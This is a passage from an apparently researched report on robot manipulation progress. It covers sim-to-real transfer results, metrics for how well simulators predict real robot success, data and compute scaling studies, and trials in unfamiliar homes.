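Simulation can nevertheless teach this skill. *InsertAnything* (2026) reports a policy that trained only on a simulated hexagonal part and then succeeded in 95.0% of attempts across eight real insertion tasks it had never seen. In other tests, the method worked with clearances as small as 0.02 millimeters. It uses force readings, which the team smoothed to make them usable. *Blind Precise Assembly* (2026) describes an arm that has no force sensor or camera, only measurements of its own joints and gripper.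 The arm presses the peg against the surface and sweeps it around until it drops into the hole. This worked in 173 of 237 real trials, or 73%, and in 66% with a tighter peg that had half a millimeter of clearance on each side. Every trial began with the peg in the gripper and touching the surface near the hole, so the robot didn't have to pick up the peg or bring it to the hole.

Robots' handling of cloth has improved faster than the experts quoted earlier might suggest. Hu and colleagues trained policies on 200 simulated demonstrations per task and transferred them zero-shot to five real tasks with soft objects, including plastic bags. The policies averaged 91% success and exceeded 80% on every task. An earlier system that also worked from ordinary color images had averaged 58% on four garment tasks. The team used a simulator that keeps cloth and gripper from passing through each other,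 and took stiffness and friction from laboratory measurements of real fabrics. They also matched the color errors of their cameras. When they left out the color matching, success fell to zero on all five tasks, so good physics alone was not enough.

Other results with fabric are similar. *RotateIt! Fast and Reliable Single-Arm Garment Unfolding via Online-Adaptive Dynamic Rotation* (2026) reports that performance dropped only about 3 points from simulation to a real robot that spins crumpled clothes open. π0.5 had already been trained on thousands of hours of general data from real robots, but in *FabricBench* (2026) it failed all 20 real attempts at each of six fabric tasks until the team trained it on simulated demonstrations.

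Cable is a useful case because the simulation was so crude. In *SILO*, Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026) modeled a cable as a chain of rigid capsules with springs at the joints, and let the springs' resting positions drift so that the cable would stay bent. They don't claim that the model matches any real material, but it runs fast enough for thousands of parallel simulations. They used reinforcement learning only for the hard part, threading a cable through one clip, and scripted the other movements.

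A simulator stays in the control loop while the system runs. At each step it copies the real arm's joint angles, and a camera supplies the cable's position. The policy chooses an action, the simulated arm carries it out, and the real arm moves to the resulting position. The real motors therefore don't have to respond to commands exactly as the simulated ones do. The robot routed cables through up to three clips, more reliably and about twice as fast as the best earlier learning method, which had needed thousands of demonstrations. As far as the authors know, this was the first successful transfer of its kind for multi-stage cable routing. As with the robot that walked through snow it had never encountered in simulation, covering the right range of disturbances seems to have mattered more than accuracy.

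The system had to know in advance where the clips were, which is typical of this group of successes. In most of them, engineers built a simulator or a control scheme for one family of tasks. A forecaster should probably expect simulation to take over such families one at a time, at a pace set by how quickly people, or AI systems that write code, can build the tools for each.

### Where transfer still fails

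Turning an object within the fingers remains one of the weakest skills. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) reports ten trials per policy with a cube in a LEAP Hand, another multi-fingered robot hand. The best policy averaged 2.0 successful turns in a row, far below its simulated performance, even though the team had calibrated the simulator to the hardware and randomized it. A policy trained on several kinds of hand averaged 1.1. OpenAI's figure of 18.8 came from different hardware in a cage of tracking cameras, so the comparison does not show that the field has gone backward. Still, the skill is not routine after eight years of cheaper computing. Better use of force may help. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reports zero-shot transfer of force-aware grasping and manipulation to a five-fingered hand.

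Precise assembly also becomes much less reliable when the robot has to do the whole job. In *Play2Perfect* (2026), the robot had to pick up a part, turn it, carry it and fit it. It succeeded in all 10 attempts with 10 millimeters of clearance, 9 of 10 with 2 millimeters, and 6 of 10 with half a millimeter. It completed both steps of a two-step beam assembly in 12 of 20 attempts, and inserted and screwed in a table leg in 5 of 10. Of the 18 failures across all 60 attempts, eight were drops, six were timeouts, and four happened because the vision system lost track of the part.

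Moving clothes folding from simulation to real robots can still fail completely without a specially built simulator. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a policy that won the simulated round of a 2026 garment-folding contest after three months of work. The move to a real two-armed robot then had to be done in little more than a week, and zero-shot transfer did not work. The policy depended on such fine details of the simulated images that resizing them in two steps instead of one, a change people can hardly see, sharply reduced its success even in simulation. *Instant-Fold* (2026) achieved zero-shot folding on eight real garments, but lists failures caused by the arms blocking the overhead camera and by controller faults, as well as by mismatched physics.

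Several of these failures involve vision more than contact, and *DEXTERA* (2026) offers a rough way to separate the two. It replayed fixed movements across simulation and reality on two dexterous robot platforms, and 343 of 390 replays (88%) succeeded. Learned policies, which have to choose their movements from camera images, did worse on a smaller set of tasks. Training on both simulated and real examples raised their average success from 29.2% to 61.9%. The tasks differ, so the results are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that contact physics was not the main obstacle there. This mildly supports a forecast of fast automation, since perception has tended to improve with general progress in AI.

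Even the best of these success rates would be low for a factory. A robot that inserts a part every 15 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time fails 12 times an hour. How much these failures matter depends on whether the robot can detect them and retry without help. Most of these experiments counted single attempts and did not measure recovery.

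## How well simulated scores predict real ones

Developers also use simulators to test policies, including those trained entirely on real data. Tests on a robot are slow because someone has to put the objects back after every attempt, and comparing a few versions of a policy can take hundreds of attempts. If simulated scores predicted real ones, developers could try far more ideas per week, and forecasters could measure progress directly from simulated benchmarks.

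In *paired evaluation*, researchers run the same policies in a simulator and on a robot, with the same tasks, starting positions and rule for success, and compare the scores to see how well the simulated ones predict the real ones. To match starting positions, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, generated a grid of them in their simulator and overlaid each one on the live camera picture, so that an operator could put the real object in the same place.

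### Three measures of agreement

Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i, Sᵢ its simulated success rate, and N the number of policies. *Pearson correlation* measures how close the pairs of scores lie to a straight line:

r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[ Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² · Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² ],

where the bars mark averages over the policies. A value of 1 means a perfect rising line, and 0 means no linear relationship. *Rank correlation* (Spearman's ρ) is the same calculation applied to the policies' ranks, so it depends only on their order.

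Neither measure shows directly how costly a wrong ranking would be. Swapping two nearly equal policies does little harm. *Mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, therefore weights each mistake by the real difference between the two policies:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1[(Sᵢ < Sⱼ) ≠ (Rᵢ < Rⱼ)].

The last factor is 1 when the simulator puts a pair of policies in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. The formula averages every policy's worst misordering, so a lower score is better.

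Suppose policies A, B and C have real scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and simulated scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2. The simulator wrongly ranks B above A, and their real scores differ by 0.2. That is the worst misordering for both A and B, and C has none, so MMRV is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3, or about 0.13. The Pearson correlation is 0.80 and the rank correlation is 0.5. A developer who relied on the simulator would choose B, whose real success rate is 20 percentage points lower than A's.

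MMRV can make a useless simulator look passable. If all three policies scored zero in simulation, MMRV would be 0.23, compared with 0.43 if the simulator reversed their true order. Zhang and colleagues saw this problem when they tested rope-handling policies in a standard simulator. The policies nearly always failed there, which left few scores to misorder, so MMRV was a moderate 0.27 even though the Pearson correlation was only 0.24.

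### Simulators built on physics

One of the broadest comparisons found only moderate agreement. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports on five vision-language-action models, which the team tested in three existing simulators and on a real arm. The tests covered nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones. The team varied the scene's appearance, the layout of the table, the wording of the instruction, and the objects. Averaged over these changes, the results were:

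| Simulator | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER (no test with unfamiliar objects) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |

Agreement also varied within each simulator. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five policies matched the real one exactly when the wording changed, but had zero rank correlation with it when the scene's appearance changed. Some of this variation is probably chance, since five policies give only ten pairs to compare. Of the three simulators, only REALM reproduced the overall pattern of weaknesses, in which unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by a changed layout.

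More simulated attempts cannot make up for a shortage of real ones. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) describes 3,876 simulated episodes with five policies in SIMPLER's software. The simulator ranked about eight of the ten pairs of policies correctly. A refined way of choosing test conditions changed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), a measure of ranking error, from 0.064 to 0.056. The uncertainty in the real success rates was far larger than this difference, so it was impossible to tell whether the refinement had helped.

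Most of the higher correlations come from teams testing simulators they built themselves, often as close copies of a single workspace. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed a table and its surroundings from a short video and compared three policies on two tasks, with 15 trials of each policy on each task. The correlations were 0.98 and 0.99, and the simulator ranked the policies correctly on both tasks. But three policies can be ranked in only six ways, so a simulator with no predictive value would get the ranking right one time in six on each task.

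To build copies of soft objects, Zhang and colleagues scanned the scene with a phone, then filmed a person handling each object and adjusted a network of simulated masses and springs until it moved the same way. They tested four kinds of policy, saved at several stages of training, with 16 to 27 attempts each. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.94 for packing a plush toy into a box, 0.90 for threading a rope through a clip, and 0.92 for pushing a T-shaped block. For the toy, it fell to 0.81 when the team didn't match the colors of the simulated and real cameras, and to 0.69 when they gave all the springs the same stiffness. The simulator also helped show when to stop training, since one policy's success at packing the toy peaked at 5,000 training steps and was lower at 7,000 in both simulation and reality.

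Broad simulated benchmarks can also rank policies well, at least for simple tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of simulated rooms from the Allen Institute for AI. The team compared policies' scores on picking up objects in these rooms with results from 752 real picking tasks in RoboArena, a program of real-robot tests shared among laboratories. The Pearson correlation was 0.96. The team took the real scores from existing records and did not rerun the same scenes, so this was not strictly a paired evaluation. The scoring rules also differed, since RoboArena gave credit for partial success. The correlations for opening and closing drawers and doors were positive, but with fewer real episodes and greater uncertainty.

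### Comparing tasks instead of policies

Some studies report a correlation across tasks rather than across policies. The robotics company X Square Robot made simulated copies of eight real tasks and tested a single policy, trained only on real data, on all of them. Its *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) gives a correlation between simulated and real scores of 0.74 for success and 0.84 for progress, which also credits completed steps. These figures measure how well the simulator predicts which tasks will be hard for this policy, but not whether simulated scores would identify the better of two policies.

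The correlations were 0.96 and 0.99 on the five easier tasks, but lower when the three precision tasks were included. The robot put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real attempts and none of the simulated ones. In simulation, a failed placement could fold the glasses' legs, leaving the glasses in a position that wasn't in the policy's training data. On one of the easier tasks, the policy put a spoon in a bowl in all of the real attempts and 80% of the simulated ones. But in a typical simulated run it needed about ten tries to pick up the spoon, while the real robot picked it up on the first try.

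Combining several policies and several tasks in one correlation can hide errors in how a simulator ranks the policies on each task. Suppose two policies have real scores of 0.9 and 0.8 on an easy task, and 0.2 and 0.1 on a hard one. If a simulator swaps the two scores within each task, it ranks the wrong policy first both times, yet the correlation over all four pairs is 0.96 because the simulated scores are still higher on the easy task. *H2RBench* (2026) explains that researchers pool results anyway because rank statistics for a single task are unstable with only four methods per task. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 from four policies on three tasks, at several levels of difficulty, and some of that agreement may come from the differences in difficulty.

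### Learned video models as test environments

A *learned world model* is a neural network trained to predict what a robot's cameras will see after each action. It can replace the physics simulator in a test:

1. The model starts from a real camera image of the scene.
2. The policy looks at the image and chooses an action.
3. The model predicts the next image from the recent images and actions.
4. The policy acts on the predicted image, and the cycle repeats until the attempt ends.

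The model in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) learns from recordings how rope and cloth behave, so nobody has to write equations for them. The main difficulty is that each prediction becomes part of the input for the next one, so errors build up. Wang, Syed and colleagues added small amounts of noise to the earlier images during training, which made the model less sensitive to errors in its own predictions. It then ran stably for more than ten minutes at 15 frames per second on one consumer graphics card. The recordings for each task took one person about six hours.

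The team tested four kinds of policy, at several stages of training, from 20 matched starting positions on each of four tasks. Simulated and real scores correlated strongly on all four, though the simulated scores were slightly too high on three. The starting positions resembled the model's training data, so the test provides little evidence of how the model would handle an unusual scene.

Other learned models match real results even more closely. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard across eight policies, using about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The agreement improved as the number of trials increased. GPT-4o, a language model, scored the attempts. A physics simulator can check success from the stored positions of objects, but a video model produces only images, so its scores also depend on how well a person or another model judges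 those images.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) has some of the best evidence on how closely simulated scores match real ones. Its world model, which also covers how attempts fail, predicted policies' real success rates with an average error of 2.41 percentage points over 90 matched sessions. It also ranked the policies correctly, except that it predicted a tie between two whose real success counts differed by one.

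### Why a high correlation can hide wrong scores

Shifting or stretching all the scores by a constant doesn't change their correlation. If a simulator gave every policy exactly half its real score, A, B and C from the earlier example would score 0.4, 0.3 and 0.15. Both correlations would be 1 and MMRV would be 0, yet A, which succeeds 80% of the time in reality, would appear to fail more often than not.

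In the *DREAM* experiment, simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success in five of six comparisons, despite near-perfect correlations. With 15 trials, that gap is only one or two attempts per policy, but its consistent direction suggests a real bias. A forecaster can't correct for this by adding ten points to every simulated score, because Wang and colleagues' model scored too high on most tasks, and X Square Robot's simulator was 20 points too low on one task and 70 points too low on another.

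Correlation also depends on how different the policies are. If the simulator's errors are unrelated to the real scores, then roughly

r = σ_R / √(σ_R² + σ_e²),

where σ_R is the standard deviation of the policies' real scores and σ_e is that of the simulator's errors. With errors of 7 points and real scores that vary by 25 points, r is 0.96. If the same simulator compares policies whose real scores vary by only 2 points, r drops to 0.27. Many studies include half-trained or weaker policies to get a wide range of scores. Sato and colleagues trained one policy from scratch for this purpose. This is a reasonable way to test a simulator, but the resulting correlation doesn't carry over to a choice between two mature products.

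### From 99% to 99.9%

The difference between 99% and 99.9% success matters a great deal in work like the earlier 100-step job, but it is only 0.9 percentage points. Even the average error in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, 2.41 points, is more than twice that.

Failures also have different causes at this level. When a policy fails half the time, it is usually making common mistakes, such as misjudging a grasp, and a decent simulator reproduces many of them. The last few failures may come from a worn gripper or a crushed package. If nobody put these into the simulator, more runs won't reveal them. The simulator also adds failures of its own, like the glasses with folded legs.

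Suppose a simulator reproduces half of all real failures and adds artificial ones in 8% of attempts. If a policy's real success rate rose from 99% to 99.9%, its simulated rate would rise from about 91.5% to 91.95%. The change would be detectable with enough simulated runs, but the policy could produce the same gain by learning only to avoid a few of the artificial failures.

Reliability has to be measured in real trials, and the published comparisons contain far too few. A policy with a true success rate of 99% has an 86% chance of completing 15 trials without a failure, compared with 98.5% for a policy at 99.9%, so a perfect score on 15 trials does little to distinguish them. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a team would need about 3,000 real attempts without a failure. At one minute each, that is 50 hours of robot time. A company can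 afford that for one task in one place, but repeating it for every task, building and new version of the policy would be much more expensive, so most evidence about reliability will probably have to come from robots in regular use.

A forecaster can therefore expect simulators to shorten the part of development in which teams choose between policies and look for weaknesses. Kim and colleagues found in simulation that covering the wrist camera cut π0.5's success at picking up objects to 2%, and that rewording the instruction shrank its lead over the older π0 from 14 points to less than one. Testing thousands of such variations on real robots would take far longer. But a simulated score of 99% should not count as evidence that a robot is ready to work unsupervised unless the simulator has already predicted failure rates that low in real use. Learned world models may eventually make such predictions,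 since their training data could include recordings of rare failures, but robots would first have to work long enough to encounter those failures.

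## Studies of how robots improve with more data

When developers can't teach a robot a task in simulation, they have to record real examples. Scaling studies measure how much the robot improves as they add recordings. If a little extra data removes most failures, automation could spread about as fast as companies can hire people to make recordings. Progress will depend more on better methods, or on robots that gather experience while they work, if each improvement takes many times more data than the last.

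Developers of language models started with a huge supply of text. According to Potter, the largest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the internet holds no comparable collection of data for skilled manual work, so robotics companies have to make their own.

### Four sources of data

Teleoperation gives the most faithful recordings. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, used about 20,000 hours of data from nine kinds of two-armed robot to train a model called LingBot-VLA. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) describes its successor, LingBot-VLA 2.0, which was trained on 50,000 hours of robot data and 10,000 hours of human video. But teleoperation ties up a robot and tends to produce slow movements. Generalist, a robotics company, attributes the slowness partly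 to operators' poor view of the scene and the delay in the controls.

Companies can collect training data without robots by having people work with handheld grippers while cameras record. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes more than 100,000 hours of such recordings from homes, shops, factories and outdoor spaces. An AI model labeled all of them in about two weeks. The recordings show real contact but no robot arm, so Xiaomi's team needed about 10,000 more hours of data, mostly from robots, to adapt the model trained on them to actual machines. Generalist's pretraining data comes from people wearing low-cost devices. The company says it pretrained its GEN-0 and GEN-1 models without any robot data, although Rivière and Denain's review described the data as recordings of real robots.

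First-person video needs only a head-mounted camera, but software then has to work out what the hands did. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, estimated the positions of 21 points on each hand in over 20,000 hours of video and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand. When the team left out the finger data and pretrained on wrist movements alone, the robot did badly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing its hand too soon. Hoque and colleagues got cleaner data from Apple's Vision Pro headset, which tracks every finger joint, but they recorded only 829 hours. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes an open collection of 50,000 hours.

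| Source | What it captures | Example of scale | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The robot's own movements and real contact | 50,000 hours (LingBot-VLA 2.0) | An operator and a robot |
| Handheld or wearable devices | Human movements and real contact, without a robot arm | Over 500,000 hours (Generalist) | A worker and a cheap device |
| First-person video | Images and estimated hand positions, with little about force | 50,000 hours (Open-HumanWAM) | A worker and a camera |
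| Simulation | Exact movements, with approximate contact | 5,704 hours (Allen Institute for AI) | $2 to $5 of computing per hour |

Human recordings are cheap enough for a single company to buy in very large quantities. *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Figure decided to spend a billion dollars over a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. At an illustrative $20 an hour, that would buy 50 million hours, about a hundred times what Generalist had in April 2026. Koetsier also reports an early sixfold rise in the robots' success at chores, but that could mean a rise from 10% to 60% or from 16% to 96%.

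### The power law

Many scaling studies fit their results to a power law,

error = k · D^(−a),

where D is the amount of data, k is a constant, and the exponent a sets how quickly the error falls. Dividing the error by m takes m^(1/a) times as much data. With an illustrative exponent of 0.3, halving the error takes 2^(1/0.3), or about 10 times the data. Cutting it tenfold takes 10^(1/0.3), or about 2,150 times. So if a robot fails once in ten attempts, its developer needs 2,150 times the data to get to one failure in a hundred, and another 2,150 times to get to one in a thousand.

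Generalist had 270,000 hours of data in November 2025 and over 500,000 in April 2026, so its dataset was doubling about every five and a half months. At this exponent, cutting error tenfold takes 11 doublings, or about five years at that pace. Keeping up the pace would mean hiring ever more people. If Generalist kept collecting the 10,000 hours a week it reported in November, the next doubling would take about a year and the one after that about two.

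*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) was the first broad attempt to measure the scaling exponent. Sartor and Thompson searched 327 papers for experiments that varied the amount of data, model size or compute. The average exponent across 131 data experiments was 0.276. The exponent was much higher for tasks the robot had seen in training than for unfamiliar ones.

| Exponent | Basis | Data to halve the error | Data to cut it tenfold |
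|---|---|---|---|
| 0.389 | Familiar tasks | 6 times | 370 times |
| 0.276 | Average of all data experiments | 12 times | 4,200 times |
| 0.155 | Unfamiliar tasks | 88 times | 2.8 million times |

These averages are rough. Some experiments had only three data points, and the fitted curve had three adjustable numbers, so it could pass through every point even if the true relationship was different. Sartor and Thompson also left out about one in eight experiments, those whose exponent fell outside the range from 0 to 1, including any where more data made the robot worse. The tenfold column is a very long extrapolation, because the typical experiment varied the data only tenfold and the best success rates averaged 67%.

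The third adjustable number was a floor, the error rate that remains however much data the developer adds. A floor could come from a gripper that can't feel an object slipping. If the floor were 2%, no amount of data would get the robot to 99% success.

Varied data seems to help robots improve more than additional data of the same kind. Sartor and Thompson cite experiments by Lin and colleagues in which the exponent was between 0.45 and 0.84 when the team increased the number of different objects and environments. An hour of data from a new kitchen therefore probably helps a robot more than another hour from a familiar one.

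### Prediction error

The cleanest curves measure *prediction error*, which developers can calculate without running a robot. It is the difference between the movement a model predicts and the movement a person made in a recording kept out of training.

The largest such study is Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025. The company pretrained models on different portions of its 270,000 hours of data, then fine-tuned each on 16 sets of tasks, including packing fast food and building with Lego. More pretraining data lowered the error on all 16, and a power law described the trend well enough that Generalist uses it to estimate how much data a customer's task will need. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 7 billion kept improving.

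Zheng and colleagues pretrained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of video. Each doubling of the data lowered the prediction error by nearly the same amount. This pattern, which is not a power law, can't continue forever because the error can't fall below zero. With only 1,000 or 2,000 hours, the models started to memorize their training videos and stopped improving on new ones.

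Prediction error is a weak guide to reliability because it counts every moment equally, while success often depends on a few, such as when the fingers close. It can also count a good movement as an error because the person in the recording chose a different one. In Xiaomi's results, for example, larger models had only modestly lower prediction error, and the team concluded that the amount of data was the main bottleneck. On real robots, however, success rose from 61% with 2.6 billion parameters to 75% with 5.1 billion and 79% with 10.5 billion.

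### Success on real robots

The same Xiaomi study has one of the most useful real-world curves. The team pretrained its middle-sized model on different amounts of handheld-gripper data and gave every version the same further training. They tested the robots on four chores, such as storing shoes and tidying a sofa, in unfamiliar places and with unfamiliar objects.

| Pretraining data | Real success rate |
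|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

As training data increased from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, the failure rate fell from 47% to 25%, which corresponds to a power-law exponent of about 0.3. On that curve, the full 100,000 hours would give about 85% success, and reaching 99% would take roughly 800 million hours.

The real-robot results in *EgoScale* imply almost the same exponent. The robot had two arms and humanlike hands, and its five tasks included separating a single card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. Its average score, which gave credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. The shortfall from a perfect score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, which gives an exponent of 0.29. The agreement may be partly luck, since the robots, tasks and scoring all differed. Still, two independent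 teams using different kinds of data found that real-robot performance improved at about this rate, so 0.3 is a reasonable starting point for a forecast that assumes methods don't improve.

A robot can improve steadily with more data and still be far from useful. Wu and colleagues increased LingBot-VLA's teleoperated data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, and its success rate on 25 real tasks rose with no sign of leveling off. Yet on the full benchmark of 100 tasks, run on four kinds of robot, the finished model averaged only 17% success, compared with 13% for π0.5, even after training on 130 demonstrations of each task. On one of the robots, LingBot-VLA succeeded in all 15 attempts at one task and in none at dozens of others.

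LingBot-VLA's simulated scores alone would have suggested a robot that was nearly ready for use. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks, it succeeded 89% of the time in clean scenes and 87% in randomized ones. These tasks differed from the real-world ones, so comparing the scores doesn't measure the reality gap. Le Fil Robotique gives only simulated results for the model trained on Open-HumanWAM's 50,000 hours of video. That model succeeded 92% of the time in clean scenes, but only 69% when it had trained in clean scenes and was tested in randomized ones.

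### Data needed for each new task

Progress has been faster in reducing the data that a pretrained model needs for each further job.

Generalist announced GEN-1 in April 2026. After about one hour of robot data per task, the model succeeded 99% of the time at servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. Across the three tasks, GEN-0 averaged 64%, and a version without pretraining averaged 19%. In one run, a GEN-1 robot packed blocks more than 1,800 times without human help. If that run was typical, the robot probably needs help less than once in 600 attempts. Generalist acknowledges that other tasks it tried fell short of 99%, and that some jobs need a higher rate.

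More data can't explain most of the improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1. At an exponent of 0.3, going from 270,000 to 500,000 hours of data would have reduced GEN-0's failure rate from 36% to about 30%, but GEN-1's was 1%. Generalist also changed how it pretrained the model, added reinforcement learning and improved the software that runs it, but it did not report how much each change helped. A forecast based on data alone would have badly underestimated the improvement. Most of it seems to have come from better methods, which AI systems that write code and run experiments may help to produce.

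Other developers also need less data for each new task. Xiaomi (2026) reports 75% success across four new tasks with an average of under 10 hours of demonstrations per task, compared with 40% for π0.5. With four times the data, Xiaomi's model reached 85%, but with ten trials per task, that is only four more successes out of 40. Zheng and colleagues' robot scored 0.88 out of 1 at folding a shirt after a single robot demonstration and 100 human demonstrations filmed from the same viewpoint. This required both large-scale pretraining on human video and a smaller stage that paired 50 hours of human data with 4 hours of robot data on similar tasks.

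GEN-1.5, which Generalist announced in August 2026, can attempt some tasks after one demonstration with no further training. According to tbreak, it averaged 59% success on ten short tasks, such as opening jars and unzipping pouches, and 83% after brief training on five minutes of data. A demonstration recorded in simulation also worked as a prompt for the real robot, even though the model was pretrained without simulated data. This suggests that simulators could also be used to show a robot what to do, while the robot relies on real experience for how objects behave.

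At least for short tabletop tasks, these results look better than Holson's estimate that each step toward generalization takes ten times more data. They are weaker evidence about jobs that last for hours, where a single mistake can ruin the work.

### Does data still limit robotics?

Generalist declared in its GEN-0 announcement that data no longer limits robotics. Its collection was growing by 10,000 hours a week without taking up robots' time, and its smallest models stopped improving before the data ran out. Xiaomi's experience offers some support for this claim. The team had more than 100,000 hours of data, but limited computing power restricted its data-scaling experiments to 20,000. On real robots, doubling the model's size from 2.6 to 5.1 billion parameters raised success by 14 points, while the last doubling of data raised it by 6. A 20-year-old has been awake for only about 117,000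 hours, less than a quarter of the hours Generalist has recorded, so the remaining difference in skill between people and robots must have causes besides the number of hours.

However, in all these studies, more data still helped at the largest amount tested. Generalist also appears able to use far more data, based on its own figures. In November 2025, its system could process 6.85 years of recordings per day of training, so one pass through all 270,000 hours would take less than five days. Recordings of human work are also an imperfect substitute for the data robots need. A skilled person rarely drops things the way a robot does, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. This is one reason developers want data from robots at work.

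The quality of the data also matters. Vedder explains in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that language models kept improving as developers collected more of the web because almost every additional page contained something new. The thousandth hour of someone folding the same box may not contain anything new. Generalist likewise found that quality and diversity matter more than volume.

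Much of the disagreement is about in what sense data is a limit. Generalist is right that a shortage of robots no longer limits the supply of data, at least for work that people can do while wearing a recording device. But error still depends on how much data a developer has, so the limit is now mostly cost. At an exponent of 0.3, cutting error to a tenth of its level at Generalist's half a million hours would take about 1.1 billion hours. Collecting that much data would cost roughly $22 billion at $20 an hour and take half a million people a year of full-time work. A large company or a government could pay for this, but GEN-1's progress suggests that better methods would usually be cheaper.

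### How much computing robot models use

Epoch AI estimated the computation used to train 26 manipulation models and fitted a trend to the 14 leading ones. In August 2025, that trend stood at about 1% of the trend for frontier AI models. Both were growing roughly four- to fivefold a year, so the gap was not closing.

Many individual robot models were much further behind. Epoch AI estimates that π0.5 took about 6 × 10²² operations to train, roughly 8,000 times fewer than the 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's language model Grok 4. These totals even include earlier training on text and images. The largest robot-specific training run that Epoch AI found, for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, used about 10²³ operations.

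Many of the strongest robot models come from laboratories that also build far larger AI models. Epoch AI infers that these laboratories had access to more computing power but couldn't use it effectively. It names scarce data as a key constraint, based on correspondence with robotics experts and public commentary, and says that hardware may also play a part. The inference is plausible, but the difference in compute doesn't show why the robot models are smaller. A laboratory might also have kept them small so that the models could react quickly, or because it expected better returns from language models.

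Later evidence does not suggest that the gap has closed. Pretraining for *EgoScale* processed about 820 million examples. If the model had 3 billion parameters and each example amounted to 1,000 tokens, that would be about 1.5 × 10²² operations, well below the figure for GR00T N1.5. GEN-1.5 is the most likely candidate for a larger run. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports more than eight months of continuous training, and IoT Tech News reports that the prediction error fell throughout. If the run used 1,000 processors, each sustaining 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the total would be about 10²⁵ operations. That would be more than for any manipulation model in Epoch AI's dataset, but only 2% of Grok 4's total.

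The unused computing matters for forecasts because progress could speed up suddenly if developers found a good way to use it. Epoch AI calls this a compute overhang. To use it, Vedder proposes pretraining a model on a large body of human or robot demonstrations, then training it by reinforcement learning in simulated versions of real scenes. Simulated practice would then replace much of the data that companies now pay people to record, at least for tasks whose contact physics simulators model accurately.

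## Trials in unfamiliar homes and workplaces

A robot that needs new demonstrations in every building can automate work only as fast as people can record them, a limit that doesn't apply to a robot that can already work in homes it has never entered. If a household robot had to learn 20 chores, each from ten hours of teleoperated recording in the customer's own rooms, the recordings would add $4,000 to its cost at an illustrative $20 an hour. Some buyers would accept that. But recording in a million homes would take 200 million hours, a year's full-time work for 100,000 people, and a customer who bought a different bed might need some of the recordings redone.

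In a warehouse, one set of recordings can serve hundreds of identical workstations, so a robot that works at only one site can still be valuable. Each home, building site and small workshop is different. In *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence called generalization the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity.

A video of a robot in the room where it trained doesn't show how much its success rate would drop elsewhere. Rivière and Denain give several examples. A Physical Intelligence robot unlocked a door and a lockbox, but it turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that the company had trained it on those locks. A robot at Berkeley helped build a simple IKEA shelf from a single type of plank, but a person did all the screwing and the last plank had special handles for the gripper. In demonstrations of a cooking robot, people had already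 peeled and cut the ingredients.

A robot that completes a long task autonomously can still depend on familiar surroundings. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* presents what the company believed was the longest and most complex task a humanoid had completed autonomously. But Figure had trained that generation of its software on data from the places where the robots would work, according to Tencent Tech (腾讯科技), in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. Rivière and Denain advise against assuming transfer to new settings unless a test has shown it.

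### Epoch AI's review of 14 tasks

In a February 2026 review, Rivière and Denain graded 14 tasks by how close robots were to doing them in ordinary use, considering reliability, speed, cost, and transfer to new places and objects.

| Grade | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
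| Validated in lab | Robots have most of the skills and are reasonably reliable in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the work in a few places or under restrictions | Transporting a person in a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the work commercially and meet quality and safety standards | Picking and placing varied items; maneuvering underwater |

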